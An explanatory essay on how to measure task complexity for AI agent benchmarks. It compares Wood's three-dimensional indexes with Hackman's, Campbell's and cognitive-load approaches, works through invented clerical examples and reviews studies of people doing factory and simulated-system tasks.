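# Measuring task complexity in AI evaluation: skill counts, step counts and Wood's three dimensions

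## What task complexity is and why AI evaluation needs a measure of it

Task complexity is how demanding a task is because of its structure, regardless of who performs it. It covers how many distinct things the performer must do, how those things depend on one another, and how much they change during the work. The idea comes from psychological research on people at work, and Robert Wood published an influential version of it in 1986. AI evaluation researchers have since borrowed it because they test systems on tasks of very different sizes but report every result as a percentage.

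### Why a score needs a scale

Suppose one AI system scores 60% on a set of single lookups, such as finding the year a company began trading, and another scores 60% on a set of office procedures, such as preparing a month's expense claims. To prepare a claim, the system has to read receipts, convert foreign currencies, check each amount against company policy, fill in a spreadsheet and send it to the right manager. Hardly anyone would conclude from the matching scores that the two systems are equally capable, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much they differ.

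If an expense claim takes twenty steps and all of them must succeed, a system that completes 60% of its claims must get about 97.5% of its steps right, since 0.975 to the power of twenty is roughly 0.6. A system that got only 60% of its steps right would complete about four claims in every 100,000. This conversion is crude because it assumes that a lookup is as hard as one step of a claim, that steps fail independently, and that the system never goes back to repair a mistake. A step count is necessary for comparing the two tasks but not sufficient, because independence and repair both depend on how the steps fit together.

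A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. An agent is an AI system that works on a task by repeatedly observing and acting in an environment, such as a web browser or a desktop. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one attempt. For an expense claim, it would include every click and keystroke. The task description is only the written instruction that the agent receives, which might be as short as "File the March expenses". It doesn't include the receipts, the company policy, the scoring code or any reference answer.

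Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, studied how well 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, represent the work people do in the United States. They contrast these benchmarks with traditional ones, which consist of single-step tasks such as classifying a text and are scored by comparing one output with a fixed answer. To succeed on an agent benchmark, an agent must finish the whole task, planning, using tools and changing course along the way. Wang and colleagues still put both kinds of task on one scale, with single-step tasks typically at level 1 and longer tasks at higher levels. On the project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, they present this "unified task complexity scale" as a way to turn benchmark scores into practical insight. For instance, an employer could look up the highest level at which an agent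 still succeeds 80% of the time and give it only work at or below that level.

Simpler measures already exist. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time a task takes a person, and anyone with an agent's trajectory can count its raw actions. Wang and colleagues object that completion time mixes the demands of the task with the abilities of the people timed, and that raw action counts depend on the agent's tools and strategy. For example, one agent may fill a spreadsheet with two hundred clicks while another writes a short script. The objection to completion time seems right but limited. Time is a good measure of how much human labour a task would otherwise require, which is enough for some purposes. But it doesn't explain why a task took an hour, which may be because it had twenty easy steps or one very hard one.

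### Complexity and difficulty

Task difficulty is how likely a given performer is to fail at a task, or how much effort the performer needs to complete it. Difficulty therefore depends on both the task and the performer, while complexity depends only on the task.

A task's complexity and its difficulty often rise together, but not always. A customs form may have eighty boxes, each calling for a different fact, yet a clerk with the papers on the desk will rarely get one wrong. A mathematical proof can be only four lines long, with fewer parts than the form, and still be so hard that nearly everyone who tries to find it fails.

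The proof may look simple only because its four lines omit the search for them, which may have taken months. But if the search counted as part of the task, the proof's complexity would depend on who was searching, since a mathematician who already knows the right lemma skips most of the work. Complexity would then be no different from difficulty. A measure of complexity should therefore count only what the task requires of anyone who succeeds, and leave out the detours that a particular performer happened to need. This rule is hard to apply when several quite different routes lead to success, because there may be no single list of required acts to count.

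Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, also separate complexity from difficulty, but they define the distinction differently. They write about learning and start from the limited capacity of human working memory. They call a task complex when its elements interact, so that the learner has to hold them in mind together. Learning the symbols of the periodic table is difficult but not complex, because a student can memorise that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Solving 3x = 9 for x is more complex. They count fifteen symbols across the three lines of the solution, and a novice must process all fifteen at once to understand it.

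The periodic table, with its 118 elements, is far more complex than the equation if complexity means the number of items, but less complex if it means how much the items interact. Both rankings are valid because they measure different properties. Much of the disagreement about task complexity comes from calling both properties "complexity".

### Hackman's four ways of describing a task

Psychologists were debating how to separate the task from the performer long before AI agents existed. In *Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research* (a 1968 report that became a journal article in 1969), Hackman complained that researchers constantly gave people tasks but knew very little about how tasks differed. He defined a task as a set of stimulus materials together with instructions that specify what to do with the materials, what goal to reach, or both. By this definition, an instruction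 to think about a picture and explain what it means is a task, but "Think!" is not, because it comes with nothing to think about.

People reinterpret the tasks they receive to fit their own needs and habits. Hackman treated that reinterpretation as part of the performance, so the assigned task stayed the same for everyone who received it, as it must in a benchmark.

He went on to compare four approaches to describing tasks. Applied to the expense claims, they look like this:

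- *Task qua task* describes the materials: how many receipts there are, how legible they are, how clearly the instructions state the goal.
- *Task as behaviour requirement* describes what a performer must do in order to succeed, such as converting every foreign amount and obtaining approval before submission.
- *Task as behaviour description* covers what performers actually do, wrong turns included.
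- *Task as ability requirement* lists what a performer must be good at, perhaps arithmetic and the use of spreadsheets.

Hackman wanted to explain how tasks affect behaviour, and he rejected behaviour description as circular for that purpose. A researcher who sorts tasks by what people do on them cannot use those categories to explain what people do. Hackman thought ability requirements were only slightly safer, because they also describe the performer.

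Hackman viewed the task qua task approach, which describes a task by its materials, more favourably than some of his contemporaries did. The psychologist Irwin Altman had argued that even with a complete inventory of the materials, one could still ask "so what?", since no known rules led from the materials to behaviour. Hackman granted that the list of possible properties was almost endless. He replied that researchers could at least measure the materials without looking at the behaviour they hoped to predict, and that nobody had yet shown the approach to be unworkable. However, he thought behaviour requirements held considerable promise. They vary from task to task, depend only on what the task demands, and already describe behaviour, so the gap that worried Altman is much narrower.

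Wood mostly followed him. In Wood's *Task complexity* (1986), the essential components of every task are products, required acts and information cues. The required acts come from the behaviour-requirement approach. The cues, which are pieces of information that a performer must process, come from the task qua task approach. Wood needed them for judgement tasks, where much of the demand lies in the material and little in visible acts.

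The circularity that concerned Hackman remains. Wang and colleagues cite him when they object to human completion time, but a trajectory also records what one performer did. Anyone who derives a measure of complexity from trajectories starts with behaviour description, and has to show that the measured complexity would be much the same if a different agent had done the work.

### Objective and subjective definitions

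Wood's definition did not become the standard one. Liu and Li (2012), as summarised by Chen and colleagues, identified 24 definitions of task complexity. Seven are simple counts of elements, information cues, goals, acts, outcomes, solutions, or alternatives and their attributes. Others refer to the connections between components, the rate at which cues change, ambiguity or time pressure. One defines complexity as "difficulty", which other authors try to separate from complexity.

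Chen and colleagues divide the definitions into objective ones, which depend only on the task, and subjective ones, which also depend on the person. They classify twenty as objective and four as subjective, namely uncertainty, difficulty, confidence (or analysability) and familiarity. Wood's definition is objective, as is Campbell's 1988 model, which includes the number of ways to reach a desired outcome, the number of desired outcomes, the conflicts among outcomes and the clarity of the connections. Funke (2010) explains complexity subjectively, through the number of components that the person sees as relevant to a solution, so two people with the same problem can face different degrees of complexity.

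Objective definitions are far easier to state precisely, and some have formulas. But Chen and colleagues think the objectivity of these definitions is a flaw, because material that is highly complex for one person can be very simple for another. They give the example of the word "dog", which a beginner in English processes as three letters and a practised reader processes as one word. They conclude that any measure must combine the structure of the material with the knowledge of the person processing it.

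Comparing AI agents requires a complexity scale that stays the same when the agent changes. If a task became less complex whenever an agent improved, the agent's progress would never appear as an ability to do more complex work. Defining complexity relative to the performer is therefore much less useful for comparing agents than for a teacher who has to decide what a class can absorb.

Anyone who measures task complexity by counting acts must first decide how large an act is. Filing expenses is one act to an experienced clerk and twenty to a newcomer, and nothing in the receipts determines who is right. An objective measure therefore needs a unit size that is fixed by convention and applied consistently to every task. Otherwise, some of the variation between performers will still affect the count through the choice of unit.

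### "Number and organization"

Wang and colleagues define task complexity as the "number and organization of distinct skills and procedural steps" that a task requires. Here, a skill is a type of goal-directed activity that recurs across tasks, such as getting information. A procedural step is a goal-directed unit of work that groups low-level actions such as clicks. As worded, the definition is objective and concerns what the task requires rather than what some agent did.

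Task complexity covers both how many parts a task has and how they are arranged. A clerk can enter twenty receipts into a spreadsheet in any order, but in a twenty-step calculation, each step after the first needs the figure from the step before. Both tasks have twenty parts, but an error in one receipt spoils one line of the spreadsheet, while an error early in the calculation spoils everything after it.

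Wood's scheme, which Wang and colleagues adopt, names these properties separately and adds a third. Component complexity is the number of distinct acts a task requires and of distinct information cues those acts use. Coordinative complexity is the number and form of the dependencies among acts, cues and products, such as the rule that a manager must approve a claim before anyone submits it. Dynamic complexity is how much the required acts, cues or dependencies change during the task, as they would if the company revised its travel policy halfway through the job. We don't need to choose between the two rankings of the periodic table and the equation if we use these terms, because memorising the table is high in component complexity and very low in coordinative complexity, while the equation has fewer components and much tighter dependencies among them.

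The evidence on AI agents covers Wood's three dimensions very unevenly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition corresponds primarily to component complexity, because they found the other dimensions hard to estimate reliably from benchmark task descriptions. They count the skills in the descriptions and the steps in the trajectories. These counts relate directly to the "number" in their definition but only weakly to the "organization", and the definition does not mention change during the task.

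## Wood's theory of acts, cues and products

Wood derives all three dimensions of complexity from a task's products, required acts and information cues. To score a task, an analyst lists what it must produce, what the performer has to do to produce it, and what information each act needs, then calculates each score as a sum over that list.

### Products, required acts and information cues

A product is something the performer's behaviour creates, such as a report or an assembled engine. An act, as *Cyber-Human System for Remote Collaborators* (2020) paraphrases Wood, is a pattern of behaviour with an identifiable purpose or direction. Moving a mouse is too small to be an act, but retrieving a file is one. An information cue is a piece of information about the things the performer is dealing with, which the performer can use to make a judgement. The amount on a receipt is a cue for someone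 judging whether it is too high, but the colour of the paper usually isn't.

Products are not scored, but they determine which acts a task requires. If a manager wants only a list of people who overspent, writing to those people is not part of the task, even if it would be sensible. Schuelke and Day (2012) retain this connection in *Ability Determinants of Complex Skill Acquisition*, where they describe component complexity in terms of the distinct acts and cues "involved in the creation of task products".

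As an illustration, suppose that a clerk has to find out who in a department spent more than the monthly limit and send each of them a message. This invented task has four acts:

| Required act | Cues the act uses | Number of cues | Acts that must come directly before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the month's expense claims | The month; the department | 2 | None |
| Look up the spending limit | The limit stated in the travel policy | 1 | None |
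| Total the claims by employee and compare | The claims; the limit | 2 | Pull the claims; look up the limit |
| Message those over the limit | The list of names | 1 | Total and compare |

### Component complexity

Wood's article presents several indexes and works some of them out for a relatively simple task and a relatively complex one. The usual index of component complexity adds up the cues that each distinct act uses, one subtask at a time:

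TC₁ = Σⱼ Σᵢ wᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of cues used by act i in subtask j. The inner sum runs over the distinct acts within a subtask, and the outer sum runs over the subtasks. If finding the overspenders is one subtask and telling them is another, the clerk's task scores (2 + 1 + 2) + 1 = 6.

Component complexity is supposed to cover both acts and cues, but in this sum acts affect the score only through the cues they use. *Determining Cognitive Workload Using Physiological Measurements* (Ma, Monfared and colleagues, 2024) applied the index to people assembling a small engine. In one stage, the worker pushes a part and then rotates it, using one cue for each act. In another, the worker performs a single act, aligning the holes in the housing with four rods, which uses two cues. Both stages get a component score of 2.

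The score of 6 for the expense claims also depends on some counting conventions that the formula doesn't settle:

- An act counts once, however often the clerk repeats it. Ten messages to ten employees are one act.
- Cues of the same kind count as one cue, so a pile of forty claims scores the same as a pile of four.
- The result of an earlier act counts as a cue when a later act uses it.
- A cue counts once within an act but counts again in any other act that needs it. The spending limit therefore counts twice, once when the clerk looks it up and once in the comparison.

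These conventions are all defensible, but each could be different. If the spending limit counted only once in the whole task, the component score would be 5. The convention about repeated acts has a much larger effect. A clerk with four hundred claims has far more work and more chances to make a mistake than a clerk with four, but the component score is the same. This is reasonable if complexity concerns the variety of demands and not their volume, but it makes the component score a poor guide to how long a task takes or how likely a performer is to complete it without error.

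The convention about shared cues can matter more than it does for the clerk. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks about a factory's data, to be done using either a chatbot or a dashboard. The easiest task was to name the day in May when the factory used the most energy. The next was to pick the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, plus a second choice. The hardest was to choose three machines, each from a different family, for three specialist crews.

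Figliè and colleagues published the counts for each task:

| Task | Cues | Acts | Component score | Coordinative score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of highest consumption | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Machine for the power-down feature | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Three machines for three crews | 16 | 5 | 19 | 6 | 31 |

The power-down task has four cues and two acts but a component score of 7, so the two acts must share three of the cues, each of which counts twice. If every cue counted once per task, the hardest task would have four times the component complexity of the power-down task (16 against 4). By the published scores, it has about 2.7 times as much (19 against 7). Both ratios are valid, but readers need to know the counting convention to tell which one applies.

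Figliè and colleagues calculated these values from the final task scripts and from logs of what happened in the interface. The scripts are the safer basis, because a log records what someone did, which Hackman called behaviour description, rather than what the task requires.

### Coordinative complexity

The usual index of coordinative complexity counts precedence relations, meaning cases in which one act has to come before another:

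TC₂ = Σᵢ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the number of acts that must come directly before act i. No act has to come before pulling the claims or looking up the limit, so each contributes 0. The comparison must come after both, so it contributes 2, and the messages must come after the comparison, so they contribute 1. The coordinative score is 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

This count includes only direct links. The clerk must also pull the claims before sending messages, but that follows from the other links. Counting every pair of acts with a fixed order would give a score of 5. Figliè and colleagues count one link for each required dependency between two acts, including cases in which a person must apply a condition or compare alternatives before choosing. For work involving several people, some researchers have instead counted whole paths through the network of acts.

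The index is narrower than the idea it represents, because it counts dependencies but doesn't measure their form. Suppose the clerk may send the messages on any day after the comparison. If they instead had to go out within the hour, before the payroll run closes, most people would say the task demanded more coordination. The score would still be 3, because there would still be one link between the comparison and the messages.

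Some researchers who cite Wood count steps instead of links. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, adapted his model to compare the tasks in 127 articles on how people make decisions with help from AI. They describe component complexity as the number of distinct pieces of information that a task requires, and coordinative complexity as the number of steps. The clerk's task would then have a coordinative score of 4 instead of 3, which is a small difference. The difference is larger if the clerk has to water the plants, order toner, book a room and post a letter, in any order. That task also has four steps but no dependencies between them, so counting steps gives both tasks the same coordinative score, although only the first requires coordination.

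Salimzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that identifying cues and steps can be subjective. They went through 30 of the articles, revising their rules as new cases came up, before settling on a final version. This is a sensible way to make coders consistent with one another, but it can't show that another team, starting afresh, would have arrived at the same rules.

*Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) replaces the count with a rating. Its version of Wood's model gives a scenario 1 point for coordination if it has low interdependence, 3 if its parts are interdependent and 5 if they form a network. It also adds half a point for each distinct act, up to ten acts. The cap matters little for short written scenarios, but a task with a hundred acts would get no more points for them than a task with ten.

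A "coordinative complexity" of 3 may mean three links, three steps or a middling rating, depending on who calculated it. The papers that report these scores all cite the same 1986 article, but we can't compare their scores.

### Dynamic complexity

A simple index of dynamic complexity compares the two earlier scores in successive periods and adds up the differences:

TC₃ = Σₜ ( |TC₁(t+1) − TC₁(t)| + |TC₂(t+1) − TC₂(t)| )

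The letter t numbers the periods, and the vertical bars mean that increases and decreases both count as positive amounts.

Suppose that, halfway through the clerk's work, an employee writes that the limit went up last month. The clerk now has to ask the finance office which limit applies. This new act uses one cue, the employee's objection, and has one link, because the comparison must wait for the answer. The component score rises from 6 to 7 and the coordinative score from 3 to 4. The dynamic score is therefore 1 + 1 = 2.

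Because the index compares totals, it can miss changes that matter. If finance replied that the limit applies to each trip and not to each month, the clerk would have to discard an afternoon's work and redo the comparison on a different basis. The new comparison would still use two cues and depend on the same acts, so neither total would change and the dynamic score for that change would be zero. An index that listed the acts, cues and links in each period and counted every item that appeared or disappeared would detect more of these changes, but it would require a much longer analysis.

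The number of changes recorded also depends on the length of the periods. If a manager withdraws a new rule an hour after announcing it, an analyst who scores the task every half hour records two changes, but one who scores it once a day may record none. An expected change also counts as much as an unexpected one.

Many researchers avoid the problem by choosing tasks that don't change. Ma and colleagues left dynamic complexity out of their engine study and gave air traffic control as an example of work where it does arise. Figliè and colleagues fixed the factory data and the period it covered so that they could set the dynamic score to zero for all three tasks. Both decisions make the experiments cleaner, but they also mean that studies that use all of Wood's terms may test only two of his dimensions.

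### Adding the scores together

A total score needs a weight for each dimension:

TC = α·TC₁ + β·TC₂ + γ·TC₃

The weights express an exchange rate. With α = 1 and β = 2, one dependency adds as much complexity as two cues.

Published applications of Wood's model disagree about which dimension should weigh most. Ma and colleagues give the rule as α > β > γ and use weights of 2, 1 and 0, so their two-act engine stage, with a component score of 2 and a coordinative score of 1, totals 5, and their one-act stage totals 4. Figliè and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 2, and credit Wood with suggesting these values. With their weights, the same stages would total 4 and 2, making the two-act stage twice as complex as the one-act stage instead of a quarter more complex.

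Different weights can also reverse a ranking. Another invented task is copying twelve facts from a new employee's papers into a personnel form. It has one act, twelve cues, no dependencies and no changes, so it scores 12, 0 and 0. The clerk's expense claims task, after the dispute over the limit, scores 7, 4 and 2.

| Weights (α, β, γ) | Expense claims | Personnel form | More complex task |
|---|---|---|---|
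| 1, 1, 1 | 13 | 12 | Expense claims |
| 2, 1, 0 | 18 | 24 | Personnel form |
| 1, 2, 0 | 15 | 12 | Expense claims |
| 3, 2, 1 | 31 | 36 | Personnel form |
| 1, 2, 3 | 21 | 12 | Expense claims |

The expense claims come out ahead whenever 4β + 2γ is greater than 5α. Nothing about either task tells us whether it should be.

Equal weights don't avoid the choice of how much each score should count. Doleh and colleagues had language models write short decision scenarios and scored 4,238 of them using four theories of complexity: Wood's, Campbell's, Liu and Li's, and the element-interactivity theory that Chen and colleagues defend. They then added the four scores with equal weights. Liu and Li's score accounted for 48% of the variation in the total, Campbell's for 42%, Wood's for 8% and element interactivity for 2%, because the scores with the widest ranges dominated the sum.

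If the tasks in a benchmark have from 5 to 200 cues but never more than 10 links, the total complexity score will mostly follow the cues, even with twice the weight on links. The standard remedy is to rescale each score by how much it varies across the tasks. But then a task's complexity changes whenever someone adds or removes other tasks.

Doleh and colleagues tried several other ways of weighting their scores and found that the order of the scenarios hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. This may not hold for other tasks, because Wood's, Campbell's and Liu and Li's scores mostly rose and fell together in their scenarios. Weights matter most for tasks that are high on one dimension and low on another, like the personnel form, and those are the tasks for which it is worth measuring more than one dimension.

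If researchers set the weights by giving people many tasks and measuring how much each extra cue or link lowered their performance, the weights would describe those people. An expert who finds dependencies easy would yield a lower β than a beginner, so the total would measure difficulty rather than complexity. Beckmann and Goode (2017) make a similar complaint about research on problem solving in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*. They argue that complexity and difficulty become conceptually indistinguishable if researchers decide what contributes to complexity purely by what correlates with performance.

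It therefore seems better to report the three scores separately. Readers can weight scores of 7, 4 and 2 to suit their purpose, but they can't recover those scores from a total of 13.

### Campbell's four characteristics

Campbell's 1988 model looks at the relation between what a performer might do and what the performer is trying to achieve. A task is complex, in his view, to the extent that it increases the amount of information a person must handle, its diversity, or the rate at which it changes. Four characteristics have this effect, and the clerk's work could have any of them:

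- Multiple paths: the clerk can get the claims from the accounting system or by asking each team leader, and has to work out which is better.
- Multiple end states: the manager wants the overspenders told and also wants a clean set of accounts for the auditors.
- Conflicting interdependence: the manager wants the claims checked thoroughly and also wants everyone reimbursed by Friday, and doing more of one means doing less of the other.
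- Uncertain links: the clerk doesn't know whether a message will lead anyone to pay the money back.

Adding these features needn't change Wood's scores much. Getting the claims is one act, however the clerk gets them. The conflict between thoroughness and speed adds no acts and no required order between acts. But it can worry the clerk, and a description of the task that left it out would be a poor one.

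Wood's model is more useful than Campbell's for tasks with a fixed procedure. Assembling an engine from instructions, for example, is a long procedure with one correct sequence, a single goal and no uncertainty, so Campbell's characteristics capture little of its complexity. It can still involve a great many acts and dependencies, which Wood's indexes count.

Both models are awkward to apply to a task that has several paths to completion. Wood's formula needs a list of required acts, and a task with three good paths may have three lists with different scores. The analyst can score the shortest path, the usual path or the average, but has to say which. In Campbell's model, extra paths add complexity, but their effect depends on what the performer is asked to find. A clerk who must choose the best of five paths has to compare them, but if any of the five will do, the task is easier than finding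 the only path that works. Discretion, the performer's freedom to choose, can therefore make a task more or less demanding.

Doleh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between Wood's and Campbell's scores across their scenarios. The two scores therefore share about 41% of their variation, which is too little for either to replace the other. The true overlap may be smaller, because longer scenarios tend to contain more of everything, and some of the agreement may simply reflect text length. Even among scenarios written to the same intended level of complexity, the total score had a correlation of 0.86 with the length of the text.

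### What counts as one element?

Chen and colleagues object that the size of an element depends on what the performer already knows, and this objection applies to both Wood's and Campbell's accounts. A novice solving 3x = 9 has to handle fifteen interacting elements, but someone who knows algebra handles fewer because they retrieve the procedure from long-term memory.

The method a person has learned for solving a problem also matters. Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ngu and others of students learning to rearrange equations. Some learned the "balance" method, performing the same operation on both sides, and others learned the "inverse" method, moving a term across the equals sign and reversing its sign. The balance group had more trouble, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the larger number of elements the method requires. Both groups worked on the same kind of equation, so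 an analyst's count of the required acts would depend on which method the analyst had in mind.

Part of this objection is that Wood's component score doesn't measure how many items a person must consider at once. Filling in the personnel form and weighing twelve considerations against each other both have a component score of 12. But the person filling in the form deals with the cues one at a time and can forget each after writing it down, while the person weighing considerations has to keep all twelve in mind. The coordinative score doesn't fully correct this, because it measures the order in which acts must be done, not how many items a person must consider together.

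Beckmann and Goode define complexity by the number of cues that a person must process in parallel, and they tested whether cruder counts could measure it instead. They used data from 294 university students to compare how well people controlled four simulated systems in which changing some variables changes others. The systems differed in their total numbers of variables and relationships, and they concluded that neither total was a suitable indicator of complexity. The largest number of dependencies for any single output was a more promising indicator. Because the study compared only four systems, this result is only suggestive.

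An analyst can easily derive a version of their measure from Wood's analysis by finding the act with the most acts directly before it, instead of adding up all the links. For the expense claims, this is the comparison, which directly depends on two acts at first and three after the dispute. A chain of twenty acts, each needing only the one before, would have a high coordinative score of 19 but a maximum of 1. The sum describes the burden of keeping a long sequence in order, while the maximum describes the burden of bringing several things together at once. An analyst could report both with almost no extra work.

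The low correlation of 0.30 between element interactivity and Wood's complexity in the scenarios from Doleh and colleagues is weak evidence of how far the two differ. The interactivity measure originally gave simpler scenarios higher scores, so Doleh and colleagues reversed it by subtracting every score from 10.2. Without the reversal, the correlation would have been −0.30. Because the measure had to be reversed to agree with its own theory, it may not measure interactivity very well.

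Wood could answer the remaining problem, what counts as one act, by having the analyst score a task for a stated reference performer, such as a clerk who can use a spreadsheet and read a policy document but has never worked for this company. An act would then be anything that clerk could do from a short instruction without having it broken down further. Real performers may know more or less than the clerk, which would affect how difficult they find the task but not its complexity score.

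Beckmann and Goode similarly separate complexity from difficulty. They hold that what counts as a cue depends on the task and on the situation in which someone performs it, including how the information appears and whether earlier results remain available. They treat what the person brings, such as prior knowledge, as part of difficulty. When people do better than a task's complexity would suggest, prior knowledge may have let them group cues together instead of processing them one by one. Chen and colleagues would call the task simpler for these people, whereas Beckmann and Goode would call it less difficult and infer that they didn't go through the expected mental steps.

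The reply works, since it gives each task one score that stays fixed while performers improve. But accepting it means giving up the claim that complexity belongs to the task alone. The expense claims task scores 6 for components and 3 for coordination only for a clerk who treats "total by employee and compare" as a single act. A beginner might have to group the claims by name (2 cues), add up each group (1 cue) and then compare the totals with the limit (2 cues), so with a beginner as the reference, the task would score 9 and 5. If the reference were a clerk who had done this every month for ten years, the whole job might be one act, "run the overspend check", with the month and the limit as its cues, and the task would score 2 and 0.

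Anyone who accepts the reference performer and the same conventions should still reach roughly the same numbers. The approach that Chen and colleagues prefer has a similar difficulty. They can easily count the interacting elements in the material, but they have to use tests or a teacher's judgement to estimate what the learner knows, separately for each learner.

The choice of reference performer also limits which tasks we can compare. A benchmark might include both bookkeeping and chemistry. If the analyst scores the bookkeeping for a trained bookkeeper and the chemistry for a trained chemist, both tasks are divided into the large acts of an expert, and a difficult synthesis may get the same score as a bank reconciliation. If the analyst scores both for an educated person untrained in either, the chemistry may split into hundreds of small acts, many of which no practising chemist would recognise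 as separate. Neither choice is obviously right, but using the same one throughout at least makes the scores comparable.

For an AI agent, the definition of the reference performer has to include its tools. An agent whose software has a command that lists everyone over a spending limit can find the overspenders in one act, while an agent with only a web browser has to pull the claims, find the limit and compare the two. To keep a common scale, the analyst has to fix a standard set of tools in advance, even though some agents will have better ones.

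## What studies of people at work have measured

If Wood's scores describe real demands, people should usually take longer and make more mistakes on tasks with higher scores. Researchers have checked this in experiments, where they design and score the tasks beforehand, and in records of organisations' ordinary work. Experiments make it easier to identify causes because researchers can vary one dimension while holding the others constant, which they can't do with field records. But experimental tasks last only minutes, while field records cover months of work.

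### Factory decisions with a chatbot or a dashboard

Figliè and colleagues published Wood's scores for their three factory tasks alongside the results, which makes their experiment an unusually direct test of those scores. Of the 313 people who started the online study, 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries passed all the checks and were included in the analysis. 64 of them used a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4o, and 70 used a dashboard of charts and filters. Each manager did all three tasks and rated the mental workload of each on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that gives a score from 0 to 100.

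The total score in this table gives each dependency twice the weight of each cue:

| Task | Component score | Coordinative score | Total | Workload | Time (seconds) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of highest consumption | 3 | 0 | 3 | 24 | 100 | 89% |
| Machine for the power-down feature | 7 | 1 | 9 | 29 | 194 | 85% |
| Three machines for three crews | 19 | 6 | 31 | 46 | 359 | 49% |

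The results follow the order of the complexity scores on every measure, but the size of the change varies. The power-down task has three times the total complexity of the consumption task. It took managers nearly twice as long, but raised their workload by less than 5 points and lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The crew task has about 3.4 times the total complexity of the power-down task and again took nearly twice as long, but accuracy fell by 36 percentage points. Figliè and colleagues suggest that people at first cope with extra complexity by spending more time, and that accuracy falls sharply only beyond a certain point.

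The crew task also has a less clear right answer than the other tasks. Which day in May had the highest consumption is a matter of fact, but for the crew task the researchers used a formula to rank every permitted set of three machines. For the maintenance crew, the formula gave 40% of the weight to lost availability, 40% to downtime, 15% to alarms and 5% to how heavily the factory used the machine. The managers knew which indicators to check but not these weights, so a manager who thought alarms mattered more could lose marks without making a mistake. Figliè and colleagues acknowledge that other solutions may have been reasonable. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from ambiguity, which Wood's scores don't measure.

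The times also need some caution, because the researchers told the managers before each task how long it typically took. These typical times came from a pilot study, whose medians of 91, 184 and 357 seconds are close to the main study's averages of 100, 194 and 359 seconds. People may well spend as long on a task as they expect it to take. The tasks also had time limits of three, six and ten minutes.

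Everyone did the tasks in the same order, from least to most complex, because the tasks formed successive stages of one analysis. By the time they reached the crew task, the managers had practised with the interface, which should have helped them, but they may also have been tired. The data don't show how large either effect was.

A more serious limitation is that the component and coordinative scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.996 across the three tasks. Any effect that we attribute to the cues could equally come from the dependencies, and no statistical adjustment can separate the two. We also can't tell from the results whether a dependency should count twice as much as a cue, because any positive weights would have put the tasks in the same order.

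The managers in the crew task had to choose machines from three different families, so each choice restricted the others. Another version without that rule could have helped measure the effect of these dependencies. The managers would have needed nearly all the same cues but could have made the three choices independently, so any difference in performance between the two versions would have come mostly from the dependencies.

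Nor can the experiment tell us anything about change, because the factory's data stayed fixed throughout.

The complexity scores were the same for both interfaces, but their relation to performance differed. With the dashboard, the estimated time rose from 118 seconds on the consumption task to 339 seconds on the crew task, a factor of 2.9. With the chatbot, it rose from 81 to 380 seconds, a factor of 4.7. Chatbot users reported a lower workload on all three tasks, but the difference shrank as the tasks became more complex. They were also more accurate on the consumption task (93% against 86%), but neither group was reliably more accurate on the crew task.

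Part of the explanation may be that the chatbot did some of the acts. Of its 64 users, 29 pasted in some or all of the task's wording at least once, and they finished about a minute faster on average than the others. They may also have differed in other ways, so pasting may not be the cause. Either way, weights fitted to the completion times would have differed between the two interfaces, which is a practical reason to standardise the performer's tools.

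### Cues that people must process together

Beckmann and Goode separated some of these quantities. They randomly assigned each student to one of four simulated systems. The inputs, which students could set, and the outputs, which responded, had neutral labels such as A and U, so that nobody could rely on knowledge of a real machine or business.

Each student watched a recording of the system responding to various inputs and then took a test on how it worked. Some recordings explained the system fully, some partly and some hardly at all. Each student then had seven attempts to bring the outputs to target values and keep them there. A control score of 100 meant the best possible inputs on every attempt, and 0 meant the worst possible.

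| System | Variables | Relationships | Most dependencies for any one output | Average control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 3 | 1 | 90.3 |
| II | 6 | 6 | 2 | 57.1 |
| III | 12 | 12 | 2 | 56.5 |
| IV | 6 | 7 | 3 | 62.5 |

System III has twice as many variables and relationships as system II, but students controlled it almost equally well. This suggests that the total amount of material did not determine performance. Beckmann and Goode attribute the similar results to people choosing their inputs one at a time, so that they never have to consider the whole system at once. In both systems, each output has at most two dependencies.

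The comparison between systems I and II also fits this explanation. Both have the same number of variables, but from system I to system II the maximum number of dependencies for any one output rises from one to two, and the control score falls by 33 points. However, the total number of relationships also doubles, from three to six, and the students understood system I much better, averaging 98% on the knowledge test against 51% for system II. Beckmann and Goode adjusted for this difference in knowledge statistically, but nearly everyone knew system I thoroughly and few knew system II that well, so the adjustment is an unreliable guide to how students would have done with equal knowledge.

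System IV was predicted to be the hardest to control because one of its outputs has three dependencies, but students did better on it than on system II. Beckmann and Goode speculate that students could get close enough to the targets while ignoring one of the dependencies, which would in effect leave two. That would explain why system IV was no harder than system II, but not why it was easier. They propose testing the idea by giving the same system different starting points and targets.

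If they are right about system IV, an analyst could not determine a task's complexity from a diagram of the system alone, and would first have to work out which dependencies matter for reaching a particular target. This fits Wood's emphasis on required acts but makes the analysis much more laborious.

The amount of material may still matter, because the control score measures only how good the inputs were, not how long students spent choosing them. Setting six inputs presumably takes longer than setting three. A count of parts could therefore be a reasonable guide to the amount of work in a task, even if it doesn't predict well how people perform.

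These "dependencies" also differ from the ones in Wood's coordinative score, because Beckmann and Goode count the influences on a variable, while Wood counts the acts that must come before another act. The simulated outputs can change when nobody touches the inputs, but the rules connecting them stay the same, so a system can change constantly and still have little dynamic complexity in Wood's sense.

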